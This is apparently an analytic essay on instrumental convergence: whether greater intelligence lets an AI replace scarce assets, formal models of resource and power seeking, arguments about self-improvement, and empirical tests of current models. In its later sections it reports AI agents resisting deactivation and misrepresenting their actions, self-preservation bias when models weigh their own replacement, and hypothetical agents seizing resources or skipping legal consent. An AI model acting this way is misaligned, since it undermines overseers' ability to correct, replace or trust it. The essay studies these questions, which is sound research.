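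Widely copied intelligence would be a bit like literacy, which people need but which gives them little advantage over others who can read. If two paperclip factories ran the same model, the one with better machines, records and supplier relationships would probably do better. The reply from intelligence treats such specific assets as replaceable, but they could become the main source of advantage once intelligence is widely copied. An agent might avoid this if it could use a short lead in intelligence to gain something harder to copy, such as control of most of the available computing power, before its rivals caught up.

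## How far intelligence can replace specific resources

Premise 3 of the reply from intelligence is that a capable agent can rebuild or replace specific assets. If it can do so quickly, a short lead in intelligence could soon become a lead in everything else. Otherwise, an agent could be far cleverer than its rivals and still spend years waiting for machines, permits or customers.

Economists use a standard formula to describe how well one input can make up for a shortage of another. Let I be an agent's intelligence and S its stock of some specific asset, such as wire-bending machines that suit only one factory. Then

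output = [(I^θ + S^θ) ÷ 2]^(1/θ)

The lower θ is, the harder it is to replace either input with the other. When θ is 1, the two are perfect substitutes and output is just their average. The skill-weights model treated skills this way. As θ approaches 0, the formula turns into the Cobb–Douglas function, which here is the square root of I × S. When θ is −1, it becomes

output = 2 ÷ (1/I + 1/S)

This is the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller number.

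In the table, intelligence rises from 1 to 100 while S stays at 1. The value of more S is the extra output per added unit of S, measured for a very small increase.

| How the inputs combine | Output, I = 1 | Output, I = 100 | Value of more S, I = 1 | Value of more S, I = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (θ = 1) | 1 | 50.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cobb–Douglas (θ near 0) | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
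| Harmonic mean (θ = −1) | 1 | 1.98 | 0.5 | 1.96 |

With the harmonic mean, a hundredfold increase in intelligence doesn't quite double output, and no further increase could take it past 2. But an extra machine becomes almost four times as valuable. Doubling the agent's intelligence from 100 to 200 would raise output only from 1.98 to 1.99, while doubling its machines instead would raise it to 3.92.

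So unless intelligence and a specific asset are perfect substitutes, greater intelligence can make an agent want the asset more. This is a problem for both arguments. The reply's claim that specificity is a minor obstacle for a clever enough agent holds only in the top row. The objection is that an advanced AI would often have little to gain from specific assets, but an AI whose plan needed a particular asset would gain more from it than a less intelligent agent would. Which asset it needed would still depend on its goal, so this doesn't make any specific asset a convergent instrumental goal.

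### How tight the bottlenecks are

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) thinking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei's guesses at what might limit the gains from intelligence in the same way include the speed of the outside world, shortages of data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints from people (such as laws) and the laws of physics.

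The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) built a model of research around this idea in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, using a version of the same formula with many tasks instead of two inputs. He cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ seemed to be below zero in all of them and was about −1 in the median field, as in the bottom row of the table. Those estimates came from differences between human researchers, so they may not apply to machines.

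Jones, an economist, would need a lifetime to invert one large matrix by hand for a statistical analysis. His computer does it in a minute, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. But matrix inversion is only one of an economist's tasks, and a more general intelligence could help with many of them.

In Jones's model, this breadth makes a large difference. Suppose θ is −1 and machines account for a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. It would speed up by half because those tasks would no longer cause any delay, and by a further half because the money saved could go to the remaining tasks. If AI did only half of the machines' tasks, and microscopes, centrifuges and other equipment did the rest, infinitely good AI would make research only 1.44 times as fast.

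The gains are much larger if infinitely productive machines also take over work from people. Research would go 4 times as fast if they took over a quarter of people's tasks, 10 times as fast if they took over about half, and 225 times as fast if they took over nine-tenths. Premise 3 therefore depends heavily on premise 2, because an agent that can work in many domains has fewer bottlenecks. Jones expects superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, but perhaps only modestly in fields where experiments are a large share of the work, such as drug development and particle physics.

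He takes wages and prices as fixed, which is reasonable for a single laboratory. But if many agents became more intelligent at once, they would all want more of whatever was still scarce, and its owners could charge more for it.

### Who profits from a scarce asset

The economist David Teece studied a business version of this problem in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). He argued that inventors often earn less from a new product than the firms that copy it because an invention makes money only in combination with complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. When rivals can easily copy the invention, much of the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets that are hard to copy. The British company EMI, for example, developed the CT scanner but left the business within about eight years of entering the American market. Competitors such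 as General Electric were better placed to make, sell and service medical equipment.

Teece called complementary assets generic if they need no special adaptation to the invention, as when a factory that makes running shoes makes a new design of running shoe. He called them specialised if either the asset or the invention depends on the other, and co-specialised if each depends on the other. His example of co-specialised assets is the repair shops Mazda needed when it introduced cars with an unusual rotary engine. Drivers would have been reluctant to buy the cars without the shops, and the shops' equipment was of little use without the cars.

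An AI developer whose model needs only generic assets can buy them from many suppliers, none of whom can charge much more than the others. If the model needs a particular hospital's patient records, the hospital can ask for a large share of the profit. The hospital's bargaining position improves as models become easier to copy, because it can switch to another developer, who would still need its records.

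Levinthal and Wu draw on Teece to explain why the best new use of a resource is often inside the firm that already owns it, even if moving it elsewhere would cost nothing. The resource may work particularly well with the firm's other products, people and routines. An agent that seized one machine would lose these advantages, but it could keep them by gaining control of the whole firm, as long as the staff and suppliers kept cooperating.

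### Rebuilding the asset

Specificity is much less of a problem for someone who builds a new asset than for someone who takes over an old one, because the builder can design the asset for their own purposes. An agent that wanted a paperclip factory in another country could design a better machine for the new site and make it from general inputs, such as steel and energy, instead of shipping the foreman's temperamental machine there.

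Intelligence can best replace a specific resource when producing that resource mostly takes thinking. A company's billing software may be useless to anyone else, but an agent that understood another company's rules could write new software without acquiring the original. Better design can also make physical capabilities easier to reproduce. Amodei notes that the cost of reading and synthesising genomes has fallen by several orders of magnitude in about two decades, so many more laboratories can now afford to do it themselves.

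Other assets take a long time to build, however good the design. In Amodei's example, particle physicists have invented many theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Suppose an agent can add only one unit of S a year, however intelligent it is. If θ is −1 and the agent's intelligence is 100, its output is 1.98 at the start, 3.92 after one year and 18.2 after nine. An agent with an intelligence of 1 that built at the same rate would reach only 1.82 after nine years, so the cleverer agent has a much stronger reason to build. But a rival with an intelligence of only 2 that already had ten units of S would produce 3.33 and stay ahead of the cleverer agent for the whole first year.

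### Finding a substitute

Sometimes an agent can do without both the original asset and a copy of it. For example, measuring a protein's shape in a laboratory takes special equipment and can take months, while the AI system AlphaFold can often predict the shape from the protein's chemical sequence alone. But AlphaFold's developers trained it on shapes that laboratories had already measured, so building it still depended on laboratory measurements.

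AlphaFold also replaces only one step in a long process. According to Jones, someone designing a cancer drug also has to learn how chemical changes affect what the protein does, find a compound that disrupts the harmful process with few side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. Much of that testing can't go faster than the cells and animals develop.

Amodei thinks researchers might use intelligence to develop ways of learning from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. If they did, animal experiments would stop being a bottleneck. But researchers would first have to show that both methods produce the same results, which would probably mean doing both kinds of experiment for a while. The new method therefore wouldn't save time on the first drug, though it could save a great deal on later ones.

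For some tasks, an agent may find no good substitute for a missing resource, however intelligent it is. Amodei expects that even an extremely capable AI could predict chaotic systems, such as three bodies moving under each other's gravity, only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. An agent that needed a longer-range prediction would do better to look for a plan that didn't depend on it.

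### Persuading or paying the holder

Often the easiest way to use a specific asset is to make a deal with whoever has it. The asset can then stay with people who know how to use it, so a brand or a supplier's trust keeps its value. For example, OpenAI has engineers who work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on uses of AI such as personalised advice about pesticides. This lets OpenAI reach farms without making tractors or setting up its own dealer network.

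The drawback is that the owner of S can demand much of the output in return for it. With θ at −1, an agent that has no S produces nothing, however intelligent it is. Suppose it gets its one unit of S from an owner who bargains for half the output. If the agent's intelligence rises from 1 to 100, the amount each receives rises from 0.5 to 0.99, so the owner gets half of the benefit without becoming more intelligent. If several owners had suitable assets, competition between them would leave more for the agent.

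An agent might try to talk a resource's owner into accepting less for it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a clever agent can't count on getting valuable assets for nothing. The prediction doesn't rule out deals that benefit both sides, as most do. An AI system could also run thousands of copies of itself, each no more persuasive than a good human fraudster, and need only a few of them to succeed.

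No one person can sell some kinds of permission. Clinical trials have to satisfy regulators as well as the patients who take part. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are already safer than human drivers. So a better product doesn't always win people's consent. An agent may have to persuade legislators, insurers and voters who want different things, and some of them may change their minds before the others agree.

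### Years or decades

Amodei expects other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but thinks it will increasingly find ways round them. His main evidence is from biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers, because the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and because many could have been made earlier. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years or so to realise they could use it to edit genes.

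This is reasonable evidence that good ideas are scarce, but hindsight probably makes it look stronger than it is. We remember the neglected idea that turned out to work, but in the 1980s it would have been one of many that seemed plausible, and even a brilliant biologist might have needed experiments to find out which was right.

Narayanan and Kapoor think we should ask about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than about intelligence. People became much more powerful through tools and institutions, with no comparable change in their brains. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. In the formula, an AI that rewrites its own algorithms raises I, but the permits and test results it still needs are part of S. Narayanan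 and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it.

Both sides have since restated their views. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, which discusses the risks of AI, keeps his earlier definition of powerful AI, including millions of copies that can each work at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) maintains that his and Kapoor's framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example because AI begins to improve itself. This seems a little more cautious than the guide, which said that bottlenecks outside the system would keep self-improvement from leading to superintelligence. In October 2026 he still argued that AI resembles past revolutionary technologies, in an interview that The Ezra Klein Show titled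 *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

In November 2026, Kapoor and his co-authors criticised the view that superintelligence will transform society by "obliterating downstream bottlenecks", citing Amodei's essay as an example. This is somewhat unfair to Amodei, who explicitly rejects the idea that superior intelligence would solve every problem within seconds or days. Kapoor and his co-authors don't treat bottlenecks as permanent. They ask whether drug testing could become faster and what prevents more of it from being done by computer simulation.

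The disagreement is mostly about speed. Amodei's essay concerns the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, whereas *AI as Normal Technology* puts transformative effects on a timescale of decades. Jones's model shows why people can agree about how intelligent AI will be and still disagree about how quickly it will have these effects. If θ is −1 and computers can't do more than half of researchers' tasks, even millions of genius-level AIs won't make research ten times as fast.

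In his list of constraints, Amodei also assumes an AI that wants to obey the law and avoid harming people. An agent with other goals might run a drug trial without permission or patients' consent. It would avoid the regulator's delay at the risk of being caught, but it would still have to wait to see what the drug did. Legal limits may therefore be weakest for the agents people worry about most, though limits of time and physics apply to every agent.

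### Where specificity enters a formal model

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical version of Omohundro's argument that AI systems would seek resources. In its model, the universe consists of separate regions, and an agent repeatedly decides how to divide a single pool of resources between them. The resources it puts in a region determine what it can do there, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent cares about the final state of some regions but may be indifferent to others.

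Their main theorem is about a region to which the agent is indifferent. Let u be the best result that it could achieve in all the other regions without any additional resources. Every optimal strategy involves extracting something from the region if three conditions hold:

1. The agent can extract resources from the region without any lasting cost, and without using anything that it needs elsewhere at the time.
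2. Those resources are enough to carry out some plan for the other regions.
3. That plan would achieve a result better than u.

Specificity makes the second and third conditions harder to meet. Suppose the agent wants paperclips in one region and is indifferent to a town in another. The town has coal and a newspaper press. In the model, the agent can move either one without using up resources, but only the coal is useful in the paperclip region, where it can run a furnace. If the other conditions hold, the theorem implies that the agent will take the coal, but not that it will take the press.

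In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's worked example, no resource is specific to one use. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants to turn as many bits as possible into 1s in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit in any region to get a unit of energy, and use that energy to flip a bit in any region. As long as there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, the agent burns all or all but one of the bits in a region it doesn't care about. The general theorem guarantees only that the agent will extract something, so the example provides much of the support for their broader claim that such agents tend to seize all available resources.

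An agent with no use for any factory in a city could still want the energy that reaches the land. This is a strong reply to the view that people are safe because many resources suit only specific uses. "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" points out that each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living things. In the paper's model, the agent would trade with people only if that brought in more than taking the resources by force.

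Intelligence is harder to represent in this model because the agent always finds the best possible plan, so it cannot benefit from becoming cleverer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that "intelligence enhancement" is awkward to analyse because their agent is outside the universe it acts on. They suggest a crude workaround in which the agent can do something useful only once every hundred turns until it obtains certain resources that let it act more often.

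The model therefore can't show how well intelligence replaces resources in general, but it does describe the limiting case of a perfect planner with no resources. If every result better than u requires resources, even this planner can't do better than u.

A real agent's intelligence runs on computing hardware and energy, which are much more general than a printing press or a brand. Levinthal and Wu class energy with money as a generic resource, and the same data centre could plan paperclip production one day and prove theorems the next. Making the chips, however, takes highly specialised factories and workers with years of experience. If an agent wanted more computing power than anyone would sell it, it could face the same choice between rebuilding, substituting and bargaining.

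Because hardware and energy have many uses, an agent can also exchange them for specific assets. Suppose an agent has an intelligence of 100 and one unit of S, with θ at −1. Suppose also that its intelligence is proportional to its computing power. If it sold half of its computing power, its output would fall by about 1%, from 1.98 to 1.96. If it then spent the money on another tenth of a unit of S, its output would rise to 2.15.

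## Whether an agent would seek greater intelligence

An agent that sells half its computing power to buy machines makes itself less intelligent, even though intelligence is useful to it. So the fact that something would help with most goals doesn't mean that most agents will pursue it. Thorstad separates three claims, each stronger than the last:

1. Goal Realization: certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for many goals and in many situations.
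2. Goal Pursuit: many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow's reasons are practical. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the wealth less than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway.

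Some people reply that a superintelligence would pursue resources and self-improvement anyway because the drawbacks would be so small. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is making an assumption about the agent's desires. The objection seems only partly right. Time and energy used for one thing aren't available for another, whatever the agent wants, so an agent that needs less of them to improve itself has less to give up.

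In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin thinks the argument also needs to specify what extreme resources are being compared with. Sharadin accepts that they would serve almost any goal better than no resources, but they often wouldn't serve it better than moderate resources. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner store is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million. The same applies to intelligence, since a shopper with ordinary intelligence can buy gum about as reliably as a genius.

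A familiar response is that no plan is quite certain to succeed. A robot that has to remove all the dust from one room might use vast resources to check its work repeatedly, and greater intelligence might help it find one more speck. An agent with a modest-sounding goal can therefore have reason to seek more certainty without limit, but only if it has no other goals, such as finishing quickly.

### Desires drawn at random

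Gallow investigates what an agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and considers every way the world might turn out, as far as Sia can tell. Sia's desires give each of these possible worlds a number, which is higher for worlds that satisfy them better. Gallow supposes that chance picks the numbers, under three conditions:

- The expected number is the same for every world.
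- Each number is as likely to be a given amount above that expectation as below it.
- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds gives no information about how much it likes the others.

He proves that, for any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. Suppose studying would lead to world 1, while starting work would lead to world 2 or world 3 with equal probability. Sia prefers to study if its number for world 1 is higher than the average of its numbers for worlds 2 and 3, which happens half the time.

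With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be Sia's favourite. The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average of many random numbers. Such averages are seldom extreme, so the act is less likely to be the best or the worst. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being the favourite. We get these figures if the random numbers follow a bell curve and the acts have one, two and four equally likely outcomes, respectively. Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance.

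Gallow finds two other biases. In many decisions, Sia is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them, because a later self with different desires might choose something that Sia doesn't want. Sia also favours acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose it can take one prize today or wait and choose one of nine others. It will take today's prize only if it likes that prize best, so it will wait 90% of the time.

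A bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can stay alive for certain, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, Sia will probably play Russian roulette if it sticks to its plans.

Gallow finds no general bias towards becoming more intelligent. He says self-enhancement may leave more to chance, since Sia wouldn't know what it would choose once it was smarter. If enhancement also gave Sia more choices, the bias against leaving things to chance would count against it, and the bias towards having more choices would count in its favour. When a reader described a case like this, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

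### Whether random desires are the right model

The same reader argued that the result about pairs of acts is misleading when each act is a long plan. Suppose an agent has three days to turn a dial. It can turn the dial one notch up or down each day, or spend the first day improving itself and then turn the dial ten notches a day. Half of all agents want the dial as high as possible, and half want it as low as possible. Improving and then turning the dial up twice leaves it at +20, while turning it up on all three days leaves it at +3. Half of the agents prefer the first plan and half prefer the second, which agrees with Gallow's result. Yet every agent's best plan begins with self-improvement, because that is the only way to get the dial to +20 or −20.

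These agents violate Gallow's third condition, since anyone who knows that an agent prefers +3 to −3 can infer that it would like +20 even more. If we keep the condition and draw a separate number for each complete history of the three days, each of the twelve possible plans is equally likely to be the best. Four of them begin with self-improvement, so only a third of agents would choose it.

The answer therefore depends heavily on whether agents value similar outcomes similarly. An agent that met Gallow's third condition might love a world with 1,000 paperclips and hate an otherwise identical world with 1,001. Most goals people discuss, such as making paperclips or running buses on time, are more like the dial, in that similar outcomes have similar value. Gallow's model may fairly represent complete ignorance of an agent's goals, but it leaves out this similarity, which makes greater ability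 useful.

Another problem is that nobody draws an AI system's goals at random. Thorstad raises this objection to a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They showed that, for most ways of shuffling rewards among outcomes, an agent does better by keeping more options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad gives his own values as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had them.

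He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. An agent can move between these states but never leave the network, and in each one it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there and stay, which seems too easy a way to make AI safe. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, so the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

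Training could make real agents either more or less likely than random ones to seek intelligence. Developers want systems that do difficult work, and intelligence helps with that. They also train systems to respect limits, and a system that had learned this well might not improve its own abilities even when doing so would help.

### Power and the first superintelligence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney partly defends instrumental convergence. Like Gallow, he draws final goals at random, but he drops Gallow's third condition. He assumes that swapping the values of any two outcomes leaves a set of goals equally likely, that no set is ruled out in advance, and that there is no chance the agent is indifferent between all outcomes.

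Tarsney defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between two situations, one of which ranks higher on some scale, such as power. Convergence is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower one, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it does so with probability 1. He defines power as access to a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. The strength of convergence depends on which of several meanings of "wider" we choose.

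| What the more powerful situation offers | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| All of the other situation's lotteries, and more | Strict |
| All of those lotteries, with room to change the odds in every direction | Absolute |
| A wider range, but only after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| A wider range after relabelling, with room in every direction | Strict |

Tarsney treats cognitive self-improvement as a way to get more information from the evidence an agent already has. As in Good's theorem, free information takes nothing away from the agent, so free self-improvement is at least weakly convergent. An agent whose options would expand in every direction would also accept a small enough risk to improve itself.

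But many situations can't be ranked by power. Tarsney's proof compares two situations, described here with ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. The table shows how well two agents would do if a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0.

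| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine good outcomes, one bad | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one good outcome, nine bad | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Tarsney's conditions allow almost all random agents to be easy to please, or almost all to be hard to please. So we can't use any ranking to predict which situation a random agent will probably choose. Kinds of intelligence can also differ in which agents they help most. Skill at foreseeing disasters suits an agent that is easy to please, while one that is hard to please would benefit more from skill at achieving one rare result.

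This problem largely disappears when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whether it is easy or hard to please. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so a good chance of it would tempt most agents unless they expected to do very well without it or to lose a lot by trying.

This helps explain why Bostrom expects an agent that could become the first superintelligence to value cognitive enhancement so highly. Sharadin quotes him calling such cases "special situations". By contrast, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence in a world with many powerful agents, because seeking power would be risky and would rule out other things an agent might want.

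Even an agent that seeks power doesn't have to take it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings but would go along with anyone who suggested something else, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit therefore requires assumptions about other people as well as the agent.

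### Hiring ability instead

An agent that needs better judgement can often get it from someone else. Bostrom allowed for this when he mentioned expert advice, but the exception is larger than it first looks, because the more general a skill is, the more firms can use it and the more likely it is that somebody sells it. If several developers rent out capable models, an agent can buy an hour of help with metallurgy instead of learning it. If an improvement costs $50,000 and a rented model that does the same work costs $10 an hour, the agent would need more than 5,000 hours of help before the improvement became cheaper.

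An agent that can rent intelligence from others might still want to improve its own. It has more reason to do so if it needs help urgently, if the seller could cut it off, if it can't reveal its plan, or if any honest adviser would refuse to help with the plan. Renting is therefore a good substitute for self-improvement when an agent has an ordinary goal, but a poorer one for the agents that people worry about most.

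An agent that rents intelligence by buying advice still creates demand for intelligence, because it wants the advice to be good and somebody has to supply the computing power.

### Successors with other goals

Bostrom's list of convergent goals includes both becoming more intelligent and keeping one's final goals, and the two can conflict. The law professor Peter Salib builds on this conflict in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), which argues that a smarter AI would threaten the AI that created it for the same reasons it would threaten people.

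Suppose a system earns rewards in training for making paperclips. It makes them by bending metal, and comes to care about bending rather than paperclips. It then uses the same rewards to train a more capable successor, which discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to care about casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first system wanted bent metal and now has a stronger rival for the metal supply. Salib cites a real system that learned the wrong goal. In a simple game, it earned rewards only for opening chests, but kept collecting keys when it had more than it could use.

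Tarsney's argument for self-improvement assumes that agents are certain their desires won't change. Salib argues that an agent that retrains itself can't count on this.

An agent could also become more capable in two ways that don't require new training. It could make exact copies of itself, but Salib notes that a copy whose goal was "the metal that I bend" would be a competitor. It could also run on faster hardware. Salib considers this fairly low-risk, though it might require building a chip factory and so attract attention.

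Salib thinks whether an AI chooses to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger from a successor, and giving a successor its own goals. An AI that can recognise the danger before it can prevent it will pause. He expects recognising the danger to be easiest and passing on goals to be hardest, so he predicts that AI progress will level off for a time around human ability, at least if the decision is left to AIs.

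OpenAI's agents already do research that could help the company build their successors. But they do it because people ask them to, and they may have no lasting goals for a successor to threaten, so this is only weak evidence against Salib's argument.

One objection is that an agent that edits its own code isn't creating a rival. Salib replied on the AI Alignment Forum that the edited AI might still have different goals, and would then want to keep them. He doubts that the agent could stop just before its goals shifted unless it could monitor the relevant parameters closely.

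*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. It suggests that an AI might work out how to build one that is much easier to understand. If so, passing on goals could be easier than Salib expects. Claude Sonnet 5 helped to retrain a slightly more capable model, which shows that a weaker system can influence a stronger one's behaviour, but not that it can pass on a final goal.

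An agent might also accept the risk that its successor won't share its goal. Suppose it would achieve 10% of the best possible result on its own, 80% through a successor that shared its goal, and nothing through one that didn't. It should build the successor if the chance of a shared goal is above 12.5%. An agent that could already achieve 60% would need that chance to be above 75%. Salib's argument is therefore more persuasive for agents that are already doing well than for those with ambitious goals and little prospect of achieving them.

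Competition could have the same effect, because an agent that refuses to improve itself may lose to one that does. Salib replies that AIs could cooperate to avoid such a race more easily than people can. His argument mainly concerns changes that might alter an agent's goals, so even if he is right, an agent that avoids retraining could still want better data, more computing power or more time to think.

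### How current models behave

In adversarial tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research, some AI agents have resisted deactivation or misrepresented what they were doing. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) attributes this behavior to systems pursuing goals with tools and awareness of their situation, rather than to a survival instinct. Other researchers suspect that conflicting instructions caused at least one reported case.

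InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests for such behaviour more systematically. It has 76 tasks in six categories, including evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and deception. A second model checks each answer for the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave this test to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, saved at different points in its training. The model learned first by imitation, then from people's or models' preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If pursuing a goal were enough to produce instrumental goals, we might expect them to become steadily more common during the last stage.

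| Stage of training | Answers showing instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate rose at first and then fell to less than half its starting level. Between the imitation stage and the final version, the model stopped producing instrumental reasoning on 13 tasks and started on 3. In a preliminary test of a larger version of the model, the rate also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

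The percentages are rough. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, but on only 55% at the peak. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so if later versions reasoned at greater length, the judge may have seen less of their conclusions. The fall is still a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning encourages power-seeking. A model rewarded only for solving mathematics problems gains nothing from money or copies of itself.

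The test also does not show what models do entirely unprompted. The researchers classed 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone, although tone explained only about 15% of the variation in scores. A model can write about avoiding shutdown without having a lasting wish to avoid it.

Models' statements about themselves may be equally unreliable. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it wouldn't give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but a model can learn to answer such questions correctly and still act differently.

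Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, therefore looked for inconsistency. They asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with another that scored up to 5 percentage points higher on average. Each model considered the same 1,000 scenarios twice, once in the role of the current system and once as its proposed replacement. They counted a case as self-preservation if the model favoured keeping the current system when in that role, but favoured replacing it when in the role of the replacement.

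The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%. Many models invented switching costs when playing the old system and dismissed those costs when playing the new one. They did this most when the two systems' scores were close.

This could be self-preservation or loyalty to an assigned role. A lawyer who argues for whichever side hires them would show the same inconsistency. The models favoured themselves less when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the same system, and more when they described it as a competitor. That fits Salib's idea that an AI's attitude to a successor depends on whether it expects the successor to share its goals, though a model playing a role might react the same way.

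More reasoning generally reduced the bias. One small model's rate fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot, and another's fell from 85.6% to 41.6%. If the models were biased because they had worked out that survival is useful, we might expect more reasoning to increase the bias. These models are older than today's leading ones, which may behave differently.

Both studies concern survival, deception and similar behaviour, so they provide little direct evidence about whether AI systems seek greater intelligence. A better test would give agents unrelated tasks and a budget to spend on the task itself, on hired help or on improving their own abilities. Researchers could vary the price of improvement and the length of the task without telling the agents that self-improvement was a goal. If agents with very different tasks kept buying improvements even when hired help was cheaper,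 their choices would be much stronger evidence of a general drive than a model's written answer to a question about shutdown.
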